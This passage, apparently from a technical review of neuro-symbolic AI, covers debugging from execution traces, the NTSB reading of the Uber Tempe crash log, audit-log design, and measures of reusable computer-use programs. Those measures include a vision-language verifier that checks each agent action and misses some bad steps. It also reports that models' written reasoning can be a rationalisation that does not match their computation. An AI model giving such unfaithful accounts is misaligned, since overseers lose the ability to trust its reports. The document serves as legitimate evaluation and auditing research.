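Supporters of explicit structure make a larger claim than these experiments test. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes that robots could adapt quickly to new tasks without retraining the full system, while safeguards preserve the robots' safety invariants. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments.

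Its example is a robot that fastens screws in a car factory. A perception model identifies each screw and hole, and the program looks up the highest permitted torque, or turning force, for the hole's thread size and material. The planner may tighten a screw only if its thread matches the hole and the torque stays at or below the limit. After each job, the system can update its perception model, its planning and movement skills, or its stored knowledge. For example, if screws repeatedly go in at an angle, it may propose lowering the torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres, and a human expert reviews the change.

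A proof that the robot never exceeds the old limit of 0.60 remains valid after this update, because any action that stays below 0.55 also stays below 0.60. But tests that showed the screws were tight enough no longer apply. Raising the limit would have the opposite effect, so the expert has to examine different evidence depending on whether the limit goes up or down. The paper doesn't describe how this review would work.

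A perception update can change the robot's behaviour without changing any rule. In the example, the perception model identifies the screw's thread as size M3 with a confidence of 0.70, while the hole's size comes from the factory's design files. If an updated model misidentifies a slightly larger screw as M3, the program will accept the match and the robot will tighten the screw into the wrong hole. The torque will stay within its limit, so the stated invariant will hold even though the robot damages the part.

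Experiments support only parts of the claim. REVEL changed its networks and shields while keeping a proof, but only in simulation and with a fixed model of the environment. Zhu and colleagues computed a new shield after lengthening a pole, but they had to supply the new length. GUARDEN's new gambling rule was shown to work after recompilation in one chosen case. PatchWorld's repairs changed programs without neural training, but they were required only to reduce errors, not to preserve an invariant. None of these tests replaced the perception model that supplies a proven rule's symbols and then measured whether those symbols still had the right meanings.

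The savings also depend on how strict the gate is. PatchWorld needed an average of 17 to 28 language model calls to build and repair a program for one environment, and the result could still contain hundreds of errors. REVEL's proofs gave a much stronger guarantee, but in most tasks they took far longer than training the network. A developer could combine the two by letting the world model change whenever it passes a test, while a verified shield checks every action. The shield would limit the harm from a bad repair if it doesn't use the repaired model to predict the effects of actions.

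## Finding faults from the execution trace

When a system gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, engineers have to locate the fault before they can decide what to update. The execution trace helps because it contains the values that led to the outcome. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that if a neural network supplies symbols to a program, auditors can trace any error to either a wrong symbol from the network or a wrong rule.

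A rule can be wrong because the program doesn't do what its specification requires, which a programmer can correct. It can also be wrong because the program follows a specification that is itself wrong, in which case someone has to decide what the system should do.

### Reading a trace

For a short trace, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Work out the right outcome from the original picture, page or situation, without relying on the trace.
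2. Start at the first line and compare each stored value with the right value for that step.
3. Stop at the first wrong value. Later values may be wrong only because they depend on it.
4. Examine the step that produced this value. If a neural primitive received the right input and a suitable question, the perception model is at fault. If the step departs from the specification, the program is at fault. If the step follows the specification, the specification is at fault.
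5. Replace the wrong value with the right one and run the remaining lines again. If the outcome is still wrong, there is another fault.

Working backwards is often quicker in a long trace. The engineer starts with the wrong outcome and checks the values that went into it. If one of them is wrong, the engineer checks that value's inputs in the same way, and continues until reaching a wrong value whose inputs are all correct. This skips every line that had no effect on the outcome.

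The following example adapts a question from Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*: do the skiers in a photograph wear jackets of the same colour? The photograph is imaginary and contains three skiers, two in red and one in blue. The program contains a planted error:

```
skiers  = find(image, "skier")
colours = [ask(s, "What color is the jacket?") for s in skiers]
same    = colours[0] == colours[1]
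answer  = "yes" if same else "no"
```

| Symbol | Stored value | Right value |
|---|---|---|
| `skiers` | Three boxes, one around each skier | The same |
| `colours` | red, red, blue | The same |
| `same` | true | false |
| `answer` | yes | no |

The first wrong value is `same`. Its inputs are right, and Python compared them correctly, but the code compares only the first two colours. The question was about all the skiers, so the program is at fault. Changing `same` to false produces the answer "no", which confirms that the last line works. A programmer can repair the third line by testing whether the list contains exactly one distinct colour.

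A different fault could produce the same wrong answer. If the detector misses the skier in blue, `skiers` contains two boxes and `colours` contains "red" twice. Every later line then produces the correct output for its inputs, so the engineer can find the fault only by comparing the boxes with the photograph.

The specification can also be at fault. Suppose all three jackets are shades of red, and the neural model describes one of them as "crimson". The repaired program will answer "no". Whether that is wrong depends on how finely the question is meant to distinguish colours, and this can't be determined from the trace or the photograph.

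A missing step is harder to find because it has no line in the trace. If the car's program never checks for cyclists, every stored value can be right while the car drives towards a cyclist. The engineer then has to compare the program with the specification and check whether the specification covers the situation.

Engineers also need to read some traces of successful runs, because a wrong program can still produce the right answer. Wu and colleagues examined by hand 100 programs from each of four datasets, all of which had produced the right answer. They found that 13% to 19% of the programs from three of the datasets were wrong, as were 40% of those from the fourth, where the answer was always one of two options.

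### What "faithfulness by construction" covers

Surís and colleagues claim that ViperGPT is faithful "by construction", and this holds for the calculation. In the muffin example, if an engineer changes the stored count of muffins from eight to six and reruns the last line, the result falls from 4 to 3, so the stored numbers determined the answer.

The trace begins after Codex has written the code, so it can't show why the program has the form it has, such as why Codex interpreted "fair" as an equal number of muffins for each child. Comments in the code don't solve this problem, because the interpreter ignores them. The `intent` field in SPA's plans doesn't solve it either, because a step with the intent "look for people" would run in the same way if that description were wrong.

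The trace also doesn't record what happened inside a neural primitive. If the model returns "red" for a skier's jacket, the trace can contain the cropped picture and the word, but not which part of the picture led to the word. The model may have used a red flag behind the skier. An engineer would need a new experiment to check this, such as covering the flag and calling the model again.

A trace therefore reveals less when each primitive does more of the work. In another of ViperGPT's examples, the user asks what the founder of one car's brand would say to the founder of another's. The program finds the two cars, identifies their brands and looks up the founders, then passes both names to GPT-3, which writes the reply. An engineer can check the brands and the names, but not how the reply was produced, because it comes from a single neural call. If a program passed the user's entire question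 to one model and returned its answer, the trace would be accurate but almost useless for finding a fault.

Many language models write out trace-like reasoning before they answer, but the answer doesn't have to follow from the written steps. According to Guo and colleagues, extensive research has found that this text can be a rationalisation that doesn't reflect the actual computation. Editing a sentence of it may leave the answer unchanged, whereas the interpreter uses an edited value in every later step that depends on it.

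### Training a model to read traces

A language model can also search a trace for faults. Wu and colleagues built VDebugger in 2024 to find and repair faults in ViperGPT's programs. In a preliminary evaluation with 100 examples from each of three benchmarks, program logic caused 58% of the errors overall and between 49% and 62% on each benchmark.

VDebugger consists of two trained language models, a critic and a refiner. The critic receives the program and a record of each line that ran, including changes in the variables and any error messages. It estimates the probability that the program is correct. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, the critic marks the part that appears wrong, and the refiner rewrites only that part. The system then runs the new program and repeats the process, up to three times. In the paper's version of the skier question, the list contained two different colours but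 the program returned "yes", so the critic marked the last line.

To train the two models, Wu and colleagues needed pairs of correct and faulty programs. They started with programs that gave the right answer and had a language model rewrite a random part of each one. Where this model's predictions were uncertain, they often excluded the most probable one, which made an error more likely. They kept the rewrites that gave a wrong answer and paired them with the originals. This produced about 47,700 pairs, although some of the "correct" programs had reached the right answer by accident.

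The largest reported gain in the main test was 3.2 percentage points, on GQA. That figure compares the whole system with no debugging. Wu and colleagues also tested VDebugger without the trace, which gives a better measure of what the trace contributed:

| Measure | No debugging | VDebugger without trace | VDebugger with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GQA | 43.1% | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Average score on six benchmarks | 51.6 | 52.9 | 53.8 |
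| Programs that the critic judged correctly | Not applicable | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| Faulty programs that the refiner repaired | Not applicable | 30.7% | 31.8% |

The trace accounted for only 0.6 points of the gain on GQA. It helped the critic recognise faulty programs but made little difference to repairs. In a manual check of 59 examples, the critic marked the right place 74% of the time. The refiner's success rate with the trace varied from about 10% on counting questions to 57% on a benchmark that involves finding objects from descriptions. Similarly, when a rule was missing from Aguilar Martín's game models, the language model failed to add it even when shown examples.

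Access to a trace wasn't enough on its own. Wu and colleagues also tried two existing debugging methods that prompt a language model without training it for the task. Both lowered the average score, one from 51.7 to 51.4 and the other to 48.7. VDebugger increased the time per question by 56%, mainly because the system had to run the revised programs.

These tests used CodeLlama models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which are weak at programming by current standards. A stronger model would probably write fewer faulty programs, so perception would account for a larger share of the remaining errors. The trace might also be more useful to a model that can repair the faults it finds.

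### Do traces help people find faults?

VDebugger's results concern language models, and people may use traces differently. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians' trust in medical AI rose from about 67% to 94% when neuro-symbolic explanations replaced purely neural ones. They attribute this result to several healthcare studies but cite only one. They suggest that clinicians recognise the medical terms in these explanations and can judge whether the reasoning is plausible.

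Higher trust is useful only if the system is reliable. A clear chain of medical terms could also lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, particularly if the first symbol is wrong and the later steps follow logically from it. The improvement among VisProg's users is more direct evidence about fault-finding, but that study had no comparison group without traces.

A direct test would give people a set of runs, some with known faults and some without. Half the people would receive the trace, and the other half would receive only the input and the answer. Researchers could then compare how long each group took, how often it found the right fault, and how often it blamed a correct step. VDebugger's method of planting errors could supply the faulty programs.

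### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One person sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's log to reconstruct how the software had labelled the woman in the seconds before the crash.

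This car's software separated perception from later steps, as the stop-rule car's did, although no language model wrote it. Perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The next stage used the label to predict where the object would go. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

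The log gave this sequence, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | Continued |
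| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Several changes between stationary and the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency but held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
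| 0.02 | None recorded | None recorded | The operator took the steering wheel |

The first wrong value is the label "vehicle" at 5.6 seconds, so the reading procedure leads first to the perception software. But correcting that label alone wouldn't have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could only use their movement to predict that they would cross, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

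The middle rows show a fault in the next stage. After most label changes, the predicted path went back to "stationary" because the software had discarded the woman's earlier positions. It had tracked her for more than four seconds by the time it detected an emergency, and her positions over that period would have shown her moving across the road.

The specification had faults too. It made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered them and trained for them. It also limited emergency braking. If preventing a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false. After that, it applied its maximum braking only if this could prevent the crash entirely. The braking rate could also increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking would therefore have taken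 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum from zero, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained.

The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a log containing only error messages would not have helped find these faults.

The log also didn't show why the perception software assigned the wrong labels, and the recorded labels are consistent with both explanations the NTSB gives. In one passage, the NTSB says the software failed to label the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

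The wrong labels also did not settle what caused the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction from her in the last 19 minutes. Records from her phone showed that she had been streaming a television programme.

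The records also had weaknesses. The car's log contained a plan to slow down, but a communication delay left it unclear whether slowing had begun before the operator took the wheel. The woman became visible in the camera footage only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video, so the footage was a poor guide to what an attentive driver could have seen.

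Because the car had stored its sensor data, Uber could run newer software on the same events. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this test, which used a version from September 2018 that kept an object's earlier positions after a label change. Uber reported that the new version would have labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes too, so the test doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped. Running the old software with only that change would have shown its effect more clearly.

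Engineers might also have found the fault in logs from earlier drives. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. If Uber had kept the logs, engineers could have searched them for objects whose labels kept changing and checked what the software predicted each time.

### What an audit log must record

Guo and colleagues define traceability as the ability to log the precise, readable chain of reasoning that led to a decision. The chain should be a by-product of the computation, because an explanation that other software fits to the decision afterwards may not match how the system reached it. After a failure, auditors should also be able to find the input that caused it. The Tempe investigation suggests what a log must contain to meet these requirements:

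| What to record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| The raw input to each neural primitive | Compare symbols with the scene, and run a new perception model on the same data |
| Each symbol, with its time, source and confidence | Find the first wrong value |
| Discarded values, calls that returned nothing, and actions that a check blocked or delayed | Find faults such as the lost positions and the delayed braking |
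| The versions of the program, rules and perception weights, and all thresholds | Repeat the decision under the same conditions |
| The request and prompt that a language model used to write the program | Check whether the model had the right instructions |
| Each command and the measured response | Distinguish a planned action from one that took place |
| Warnings to people and their responses | Check people's accounts of what happened |

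The log should also contain the output of every neural call, even if the auditor has the input and the model's version. Some language models give different answers to the same prompt, and a provider may withdraw a model. With the stored outputs, an auditor can rerun the rest of the program exactly and change one value at a time.

An outside auditor also needs a way to check the log itself. The NTSB relied on Uber for the data and for a playback of the sensor readings. But the car's original Volvo components had separately recorded its speed and movement around the time of the impact, and investigators confirmed that the two records agreed. There was no second record of the object labels, so investigators couldn't check them the same way.

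A detailed log can expose sensitive data. Raw camera images contain faces and number plates, and the inputs to an office agent may include passwords. If a log stored the contents of TACIT's `Classified` containers as plain text, anyone with access to the log could read the secrets that the types protect. A safer design would keep such data in separate storage with stricter access and put only a reference to it in the trace.

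People affected by a decision may need different information than engineers do. Guo and colleagues discuss interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, in which explaining how a system works was distinguished from justifying its decision by legal and ethical standards. For example, the program that decides whether an insurer should cover a weight-loss drug could record in its trace that it denied a patient without diabetes because her BMI was 29 and the rule required at least 30. She could use this to dispute the measurement, but to dispute the rule she would also need to know where the limit came from and who approved it.

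Traces are harder to use when several agents work together. According to Guo and colleagues, logs can record what each agent did, but working out which agent caused the outcome is still an unsolved problem. For example, one agent might shorten a customer's message and leave out the word "not", and a second might then cancel an order the customer wanted to keep. Every step in the second agent's trace would be correct for the input it received. An auditor could find the fault only by following the message back into the first agent's trace, which requires both logs to identify the message in the same way.

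## Measuring whether the program structure is worth its cost

A trace explains only a single run, so to decide whether a program is worth building, a developer has to compare many of its runs with many runs of the alternative, usually an agent that chooses every action with a neural model. Average accuracy isn't enough, because two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, what they cost and how often they use the program.

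### What to count

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Success on one run | The share of runs that complete the task |
| Success on every run | The share of tasks that the system completes in all of several runs, often three |
| Wrong blocks | The share of correct runs that the safety check interrupts |
| Wrong passes | The share of steps the safety check should block but allows |
| Cost | Money and time to build the program, and money and time for each run |
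| Fallback share | The share of cases that go to an agent or a person instead of the program |

If a system completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it completes the task k times in a row with probability pᵏ. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks, while a program always completes eight of them and always fails the other two. The agent completes more of the tasks on a single run (90% on average, compared with 80%), but the program completes more of them three times in a row (80%, compared with an average of 0.9³, or about 73%). The program's failures are also easier to find, since one test of each task reveals them.

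Wrong blocks and wrong passes should be measured separately because a check that blocks everything has no wrong passes. For the car, a wrong block means braking for a shadow, and a wrong pass means driving on towards a person. The rate of wrong blocks also depends on whether it is counted per check or per run. If a program has 20 checks and each wrongly blocks 0.5% of correct runs, independently of the others, about 9.5% of correct runs will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰).

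A developer also needs the same figures for the system without its protection. For example, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but the developer needs the unprotected agent's completion rate to work out how many tasks CaMeL's checks stopped it from completing.

The larger the fallback share, the fewer cases the program's guarantees cover. If a program never breaks a safety rule but handles only 80% of cases, and the fallback agent breaks the rule in 2% of the rest, the whole system breaks it in 0.4% of all cases. Similarly, VisualCoding's average accuracy reflects both its programs and its fallback agent.

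### From a recording to a reusable program

The September 2026 study *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* reports most of these measures for recurring office and scientific work. The researchers carried out the work at Simular, a company that sells tools of this kind, so these are a developer's measurements of its own method. The method builds each program in five steps:

1. An agent attempts the task once. The attempt doesn't have to succeed.
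2. A language model turns the recorded actions into a program. It replaces screen coordinates with descriptions such as "File menu", and replaces details such as dates with parameters.
3. The system runs the program up to five times, resetting the computer before each run.
4. Two judges examine each run. If every run passes, the program is finished.
5. At the first failure, the agent continues the task from where the program left it. A coding model then rewrites the program, using the judges' diagnosis and a summary of what the agent did.

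The system repeats steps 3 to 5 for at most five rounds. If no round passes, it returns the latest program anyway.

One judge examines the computer's final state with read-only tools. It can catch a program that types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window without saving, even though the formula looked correct on screen.

The other judge looks for the step where the run went wrong. A vision-language model receives the screenshots from before and after each step, but not the task or the program, and describes what changed. The researchers withhold both because a model told that a step was meant to save a file may report that the file was saved even if it wasn't. Another model then compares the descriptions with the task and identifies the first wrong step.

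In the earlier slide example, the first program pressed Ctrl+A to select every slide and then chose blue. The judge reported that the shortcut had no visible effect, and only one slide changed colour. The agent then took over and edited the presentation file directly, and the coding model added this solution to the program.

### More consistent, but not always more successful

The researchers tested the method on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 169 tasks from ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. They ran each finished program and each agent three times per task. They scored the runs with the benchmarks' own scoring, which was not available to the method while it built the programs.

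| Benchmark and model | One run: program | One run: agent | All three runs: program | All three runs: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 72.9% | 74.1% | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 55.9% | 50.4% | 34.6% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 38.7% | 42.6% | 29.6% |
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 27.0% | 26.0% | 13.6% |

On OSWorld with Opus 5, the program completed about 260 tasks in every one of the three runs, compared with about 247 for the agent, although the agent had a slightly higher single-run success rate. The agent was already fairly consistent here, so the program had less to improve. If stronger agents also become more consistent, the reliability gain from programs may shrink further, but two models and two benchmarks are too few to establish a trend.

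Turning actions into code made the results consistent but did not make them correct. Without judging and rewriting, OSWorld programs converted from Opus 5 recordings succeeded on 46.7% of single runs and on all three runs in 45.2% of tasks. Rewriting accounts for most of the difference between 45.2% and 72.0%. It could also produce working programs from failed recordings. Across the four combinations, the agent failed all three initial attempts in 356 cases, and in 62 of those the final program succeeded on all three runs.

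A reusable program must also work on requests it wasn't built for. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Terra, the researchers built programs from variants of a task and then ran them on the original. When the variants changed details of the request, such as a date or file name, the programs succeeded in all three runs for 22 of 40 task families. When the variants changed the starting state, such as by having a document closed, the programs did so for 21 of 35. AutoRPA, a similar method, succeeded for 15 and 18 families, respectively. The test included only families whose original task an agent had solved at least once, so success rates would probably be lower for tasks in general.

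### How far to trust the judges

The judges' approval was weak evidence that a program was reliable. On OSWorld with Opus 5, 72.0% of all final programs succeeded in all three runs, compared with 76.7% of those the judges accepted. On ScienceBoard with GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 26.0% and 41.7%, so most of the accepted programs were unreliable. The judges also accepted only 11.4% to 40.1% of the reliable programs, depending on the benchmark and model. Each wrong rejection during construction leads to unnecessary rewriting.

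One person also examined 19 OSWorld runs that the final-state judge had rejected, and found that 16 had failed and the judge had wrongly rejected the other three. Because the sample contained only rejected runs, it can't show how many failures this judge misses.

Ten of the 16 failures became visible on screen. The step judge located nine of these, seven at the right step and two at a nearby one, but none of the six failures that stayed inside a script. In one of those six, the script took an invoice's month from the date of the email containing the invoice. The judge received the code and screenshots but not the values that scripts returned, so a fuller execution trace might have helped. The sample also left out failures caused by missing software libraries, which were the most common kind and which this judge could not see either.

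### A check before every action

After construction, a separate verifier can check each action that would change something on the computer. It is a vision-language model that receives the task, the next action and its purpose, the current screen and the earlier actions. It answers "yes" if the action should run now and "no" if it shouldn't. The system compares the probabilities of the two answers:

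p(block) = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.72 and "yes" 0.18, the result is 0.8. The researchers set the threshold at 0.78, so the system would block the action. Depending on the setting, it then hands the task to an agent, repairs the program, or stops and waits for a person.

To test the verifier, the researchers ran correct programs from unexpected starting states, such as a window covered by a dialog box. This produced 24 steps that the verifier should have blocked.

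| Verifier model | Wrong passes | Correct runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17 of 24 steps (70.8%) | At most 8.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 of 24 steps (25.0%) | 9.4% to 25.0% |

The stricter model missed far fewer bad steps but interrupted more correct runs. Because the estimate rests on only 24 steps, the stricter model's true rate of wrong passes could be from about 10% to 47% (95% confidence interval). The test may also overstate both models' accuracy, because the researchers had added instructions for situations that an earlier version of the verifier missed in the same kinds of starting states.

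The verifier also depended on explanations that the programs usually lacked. In the OSWorld programs built with GPT-5.6 Terra, 99.9% of the checked actions had no comment explaining their purpose. The researchers had another language model add comments because closing an application, for example, can look like a mistake without a comment explaining that a later step needs it closed. A wrong comment wouldn't change what the program does, but it could lead the verifier to allow a bad step.

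The researchers propose choosing the threshold by first running the verifier without enforcing its decisions. A developer then sets a limit on wrong blocks and picks the lowest threshold that stays within it. This method treats interruptions as worse than wrong passes, which the researchers justify by assuming that separate safeguards protect irreversible actions. Without those safeguards, a developer should limit wrong passes instead, particularly for payments. The verifier also lets an action through if the model answers neither "yes" nor "no", and it can't check an email sent through a software interface because nothing appears on screen.

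The study doesn't report a fallback share. Its wrong-block rates roughly show how often correct runs would be interrupted, but a fallback share would also include justified blocks and requests the program can't handle.

### When the program pays for itself

A program costs money to build and then saves money on each run. If C is the cost of building it, a the agent's cost per run and p the program's cost per run, the program pays for itself after

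n = C / (a − p)

runs. On ScienceBoard with GPT-5.6 Terra, building a program cost an average of $2.03. The agent cost $0.081 per run and the program $0.0054:

2.03 / (0.081 − 0.0054) = 2.03 / 0.0756 ≈ 27 runs

The same calculation works for time. Building the program took about 40 minutes, and each run took 40 seconds instead of 183, so it saved time overall after about 17 runs.

This was the slowest of the four combinations to recover its cost. The fastest needed 3.1 runs, because the program saves more when the agent costs more. On OSWorld, an Opus 5 agent cost about $2.09 per run, or 217 times as much as its program.

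The basic calculation omits several costs. The build cost covers conversion and rewriting but not the agent's first recorded attempt. Including that attempt would add about one run to the break-even point. If the program falls back to the agent on 20% of runs, each run costs $0.0162 more on average, and the break-even point rises from 27 runs to about 34.

Failed programs matter more, because only 26% of the ScienceBoard programs built with GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in all three runs. If a developer builds programs for 100 such tasks, for $203, and keeps only the 26 reliable ones, each of those has to run about 103 times to recover the whole cost (203 / (26 × 0.0756)). The developer would also need a way to identify the reliable programs, and the judges' approval isn't accurate enough for that.

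The cost of people's time can exceed all of these amounts. If someone earning $30 an hour spends two minutes on each blocked run, every block costs $1. The program saves less than 8 cents per run, so the saving disappears if more than 7.6% of runs need this attention. Even the more lenient verifier wrongly blocked up to 8.4% of correct runs. For cheap tasks, the better reason to use a program may be that it prevents errors people would have to correct.

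### Where the program did worse

The researchers also tried the method on OSWorld-V2, whose tasks take skilled people more than an hour on average. Here the programs did worse than the Opus 5 agent on every measure of success:

| Measure over 107 tasks | Program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success on one run | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Complete success in all three runs | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Partial credit on one run | 45.4% | 72.8% |

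The programs were still more consistent, but they repeated failures as well as successes. Recordings averaged 158 steps and programs 970 lines. The paper attributes the gap to information lost in conversion. An agent can read a value from the screen, while the program has to work it out again, and any mistake affects later steps.

The method was also less thorough on these tasks. The step judge compared only the screens before and after the whole run, so it couldn't identify which step had failed. If the last round failed, the system rewrote the program once more and returned it without another test. Some websites in the benchmark changed during the experiment. A developer might do better by dividing an hour-long task into shorter programs and checking the result of each, but the study didn't test this.

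### Programs compared with end-to-end models

A fair comparison with an end-to-end model would use equally capable neural models on both sides. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) came close to this, although its program could call GPT-5-mini, which is newer than the models it was compared with.

VALOR has a small language model write Python that calls an object detector, a depth estimator and, for questions about cropped images, GPT-5-mini. The competing models answered directly from the picture.

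| Task | VALOR | Best direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3D sizes and distances (Omni3D-Bench) | 44.0% | 35.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Spatial questions for robots (RoboSpatial) | 69.5% | 60.9% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 75.9% | 88.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The program helped when the answer required combining several measurements. To compare the real heights of two pieces of furniture, for example, the program can correct each height in the picture for the object's distance. Counting needs little calculation, so the result depends mainly on the detector. When Marsili and Gkixoari improved the detector and left the programs unchanged, counting accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, while accuracy on 3D questions barely changed.

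These results don't show that programs beat current end-to-end models, because the competing models in the table are several generations old. The 3D test also had only 100 questions, and VALOR had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark, though without their answers. Adding a program also doesn't always help. VisProg scored 17.8% on the 3D questions when GPT-4o wrote its programs, about half of what GPT-4o scored by answering directly.

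Among the systems described earlier, VisualCoding improved on the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GUARDEN found fewer advertising violations than Gemini 3.0 Pro did without a program.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about pictures of three objects, then tested it on pictures of up to seven while keeping the rule the same. They compared it with ViperGPT and with their own system, VLC, which uses a model of the same size to read the symbols and a fixed logical formula to compute the answer.

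| Task, with accuracy on three and then seven objects | Trained end-to-end model | ViperGPT | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten numbers | 79.7%, then 1.4% | 19.7%, then 0.0% | 54.6%, then 52.1% |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 99.8%, then 52.0% | 85.7%, then 42.7% | 97.4%, then 60.3% |
| Do shapes of the same kind share a colour? | 100.0%, then 57.8% | 96.6%, then 84.7% | 96.0%, then 92.2% |

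The end-to-end model was best on all three tasks when the pictures resembled its training data but did much worse when they contained more objects. VLC held up better because its formula still applied. ViperGPT's programs were also correct, according to Chen and colleagues, but its detector often failed to find the digits.

VLC's accuracy on the odd-number task also overstates how well it read the pictures. With seven digits, it gave the right answer for 60.3% of the pictures but read every digit correctly in only 48.8%. Two misread digits can cancel out, leaving the count odd or even as before. Training the model to recognise digits raised these figures to 83.8% and 74.9%.

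The experiment favoured the formula in some respects. People supplied the right rule, the tasks were simple, and the end-to-end model trained only on pictures with three objects. The experiment doesn't show how a current frontier model would perform, or one trained on pictures with varying numbers of objects.

### Why driving companies choose differently

Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice but publish little evidence outsiders could use to compare their designs. Their explanations are claims by companies with a commercial interest in their own approaches.

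Besides supporting the validation layer described earlier, explicit objects and road elements make large simulations cheaper to run, according to Waymo, and provide feedback that software can check when training or evaluating the driving model. Engineers can keep these outputs without building each part separately. Waymo abandoned its earlier collection of specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, because it became too hard to maintain.

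In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, claims that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes also favour its large head start, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

The British developer Wayve takes the end-to-end approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, built the company because he believed one large network would outperform separate, hand-coded parts. He claims that such a network can adapt to new vehicles and cities in weeks. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve's cars have driven in London since 2020 with legally required safety drivers. Because the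 fallback is a person, a comparison with a driverless service would have to count how often that person takes over.

The companies are therefore making claims about different measures, with Waymo emphasising the checking of each plan and Wayve the cost of moving to a new place. Waymo also reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, but that figure covers its whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads, so we can't tell from it how much the explicit objects contributed.

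The designs aren't always clearly distinct either. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's research model EMMA maps camera images directly to a driving path but also outputs objects and road elements. The model may not have used those outputs to choose the path. A separate check can still reject a path through a crossing if the model also lists a pedestrian there, but not if the model misses the pedestrian in both outputs.

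Waymo could measure its validation layer the way the computer-use researchers propose measuring their verifier. It could run the layer in simulation without enforcing its decisions, then count the crashes the layer would have prevented and the safe plans it would have blocked. Rerunning the simulations with those decisions enforced would show whether they caused new problems, such as sudden braking in front of another car.

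### Two decisions

Suppose a company files 500 expense reports a month through the same web form. The employee's name, the date and the amounts vary, but the steps rarely do. The company could use the costs from ScienceBoard with GPT-5.6 Terra as a rough guide and make the decision as follows:

1. Break-even: 27 runs is less than two days of work, so the build cost hardly matters even if several attempts fail.
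2. Reliability: the company runs the program on 300 old reports in a test copy of the system, which costs about $1.62. If every report is right, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (95% confidence), provided that new reports resemble the old ones.
3. Safety check: before submitting a report, the program compares the total with the sum of the receipts. The company counts wrong blocks on correct reports and wrong passes on reports with planted errors.
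4. Fallback: if 10% of the reports need an agent, for example because they include foreign currency, the monthly cost is about $6.75, compared with $40.50 for using the agent every time. The 300 successful tests say nothing about the reports that the agent handles, so a person reviews those.

The program is a good choice here mainly because its behaviour is easy to test. The company should repeat the tests whenever the form changes. It should also keep measuring the fallback share, since a rise may be the earliest sign that the program no longer fits the work.

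Now suppose a manager asks for a comparison of suppliers four times a year. Each request involves different products and websites, takes a person more than an hour, and requires judgement about which offers are comparable. To build a program, the system would first need an agent to attempt the task, and that attempt would already produce the comparison. Converting an attempt into a program cost $8.20 on average for the long tasks in OSWorld-V2, and the program would be of little use for the manager's next request.

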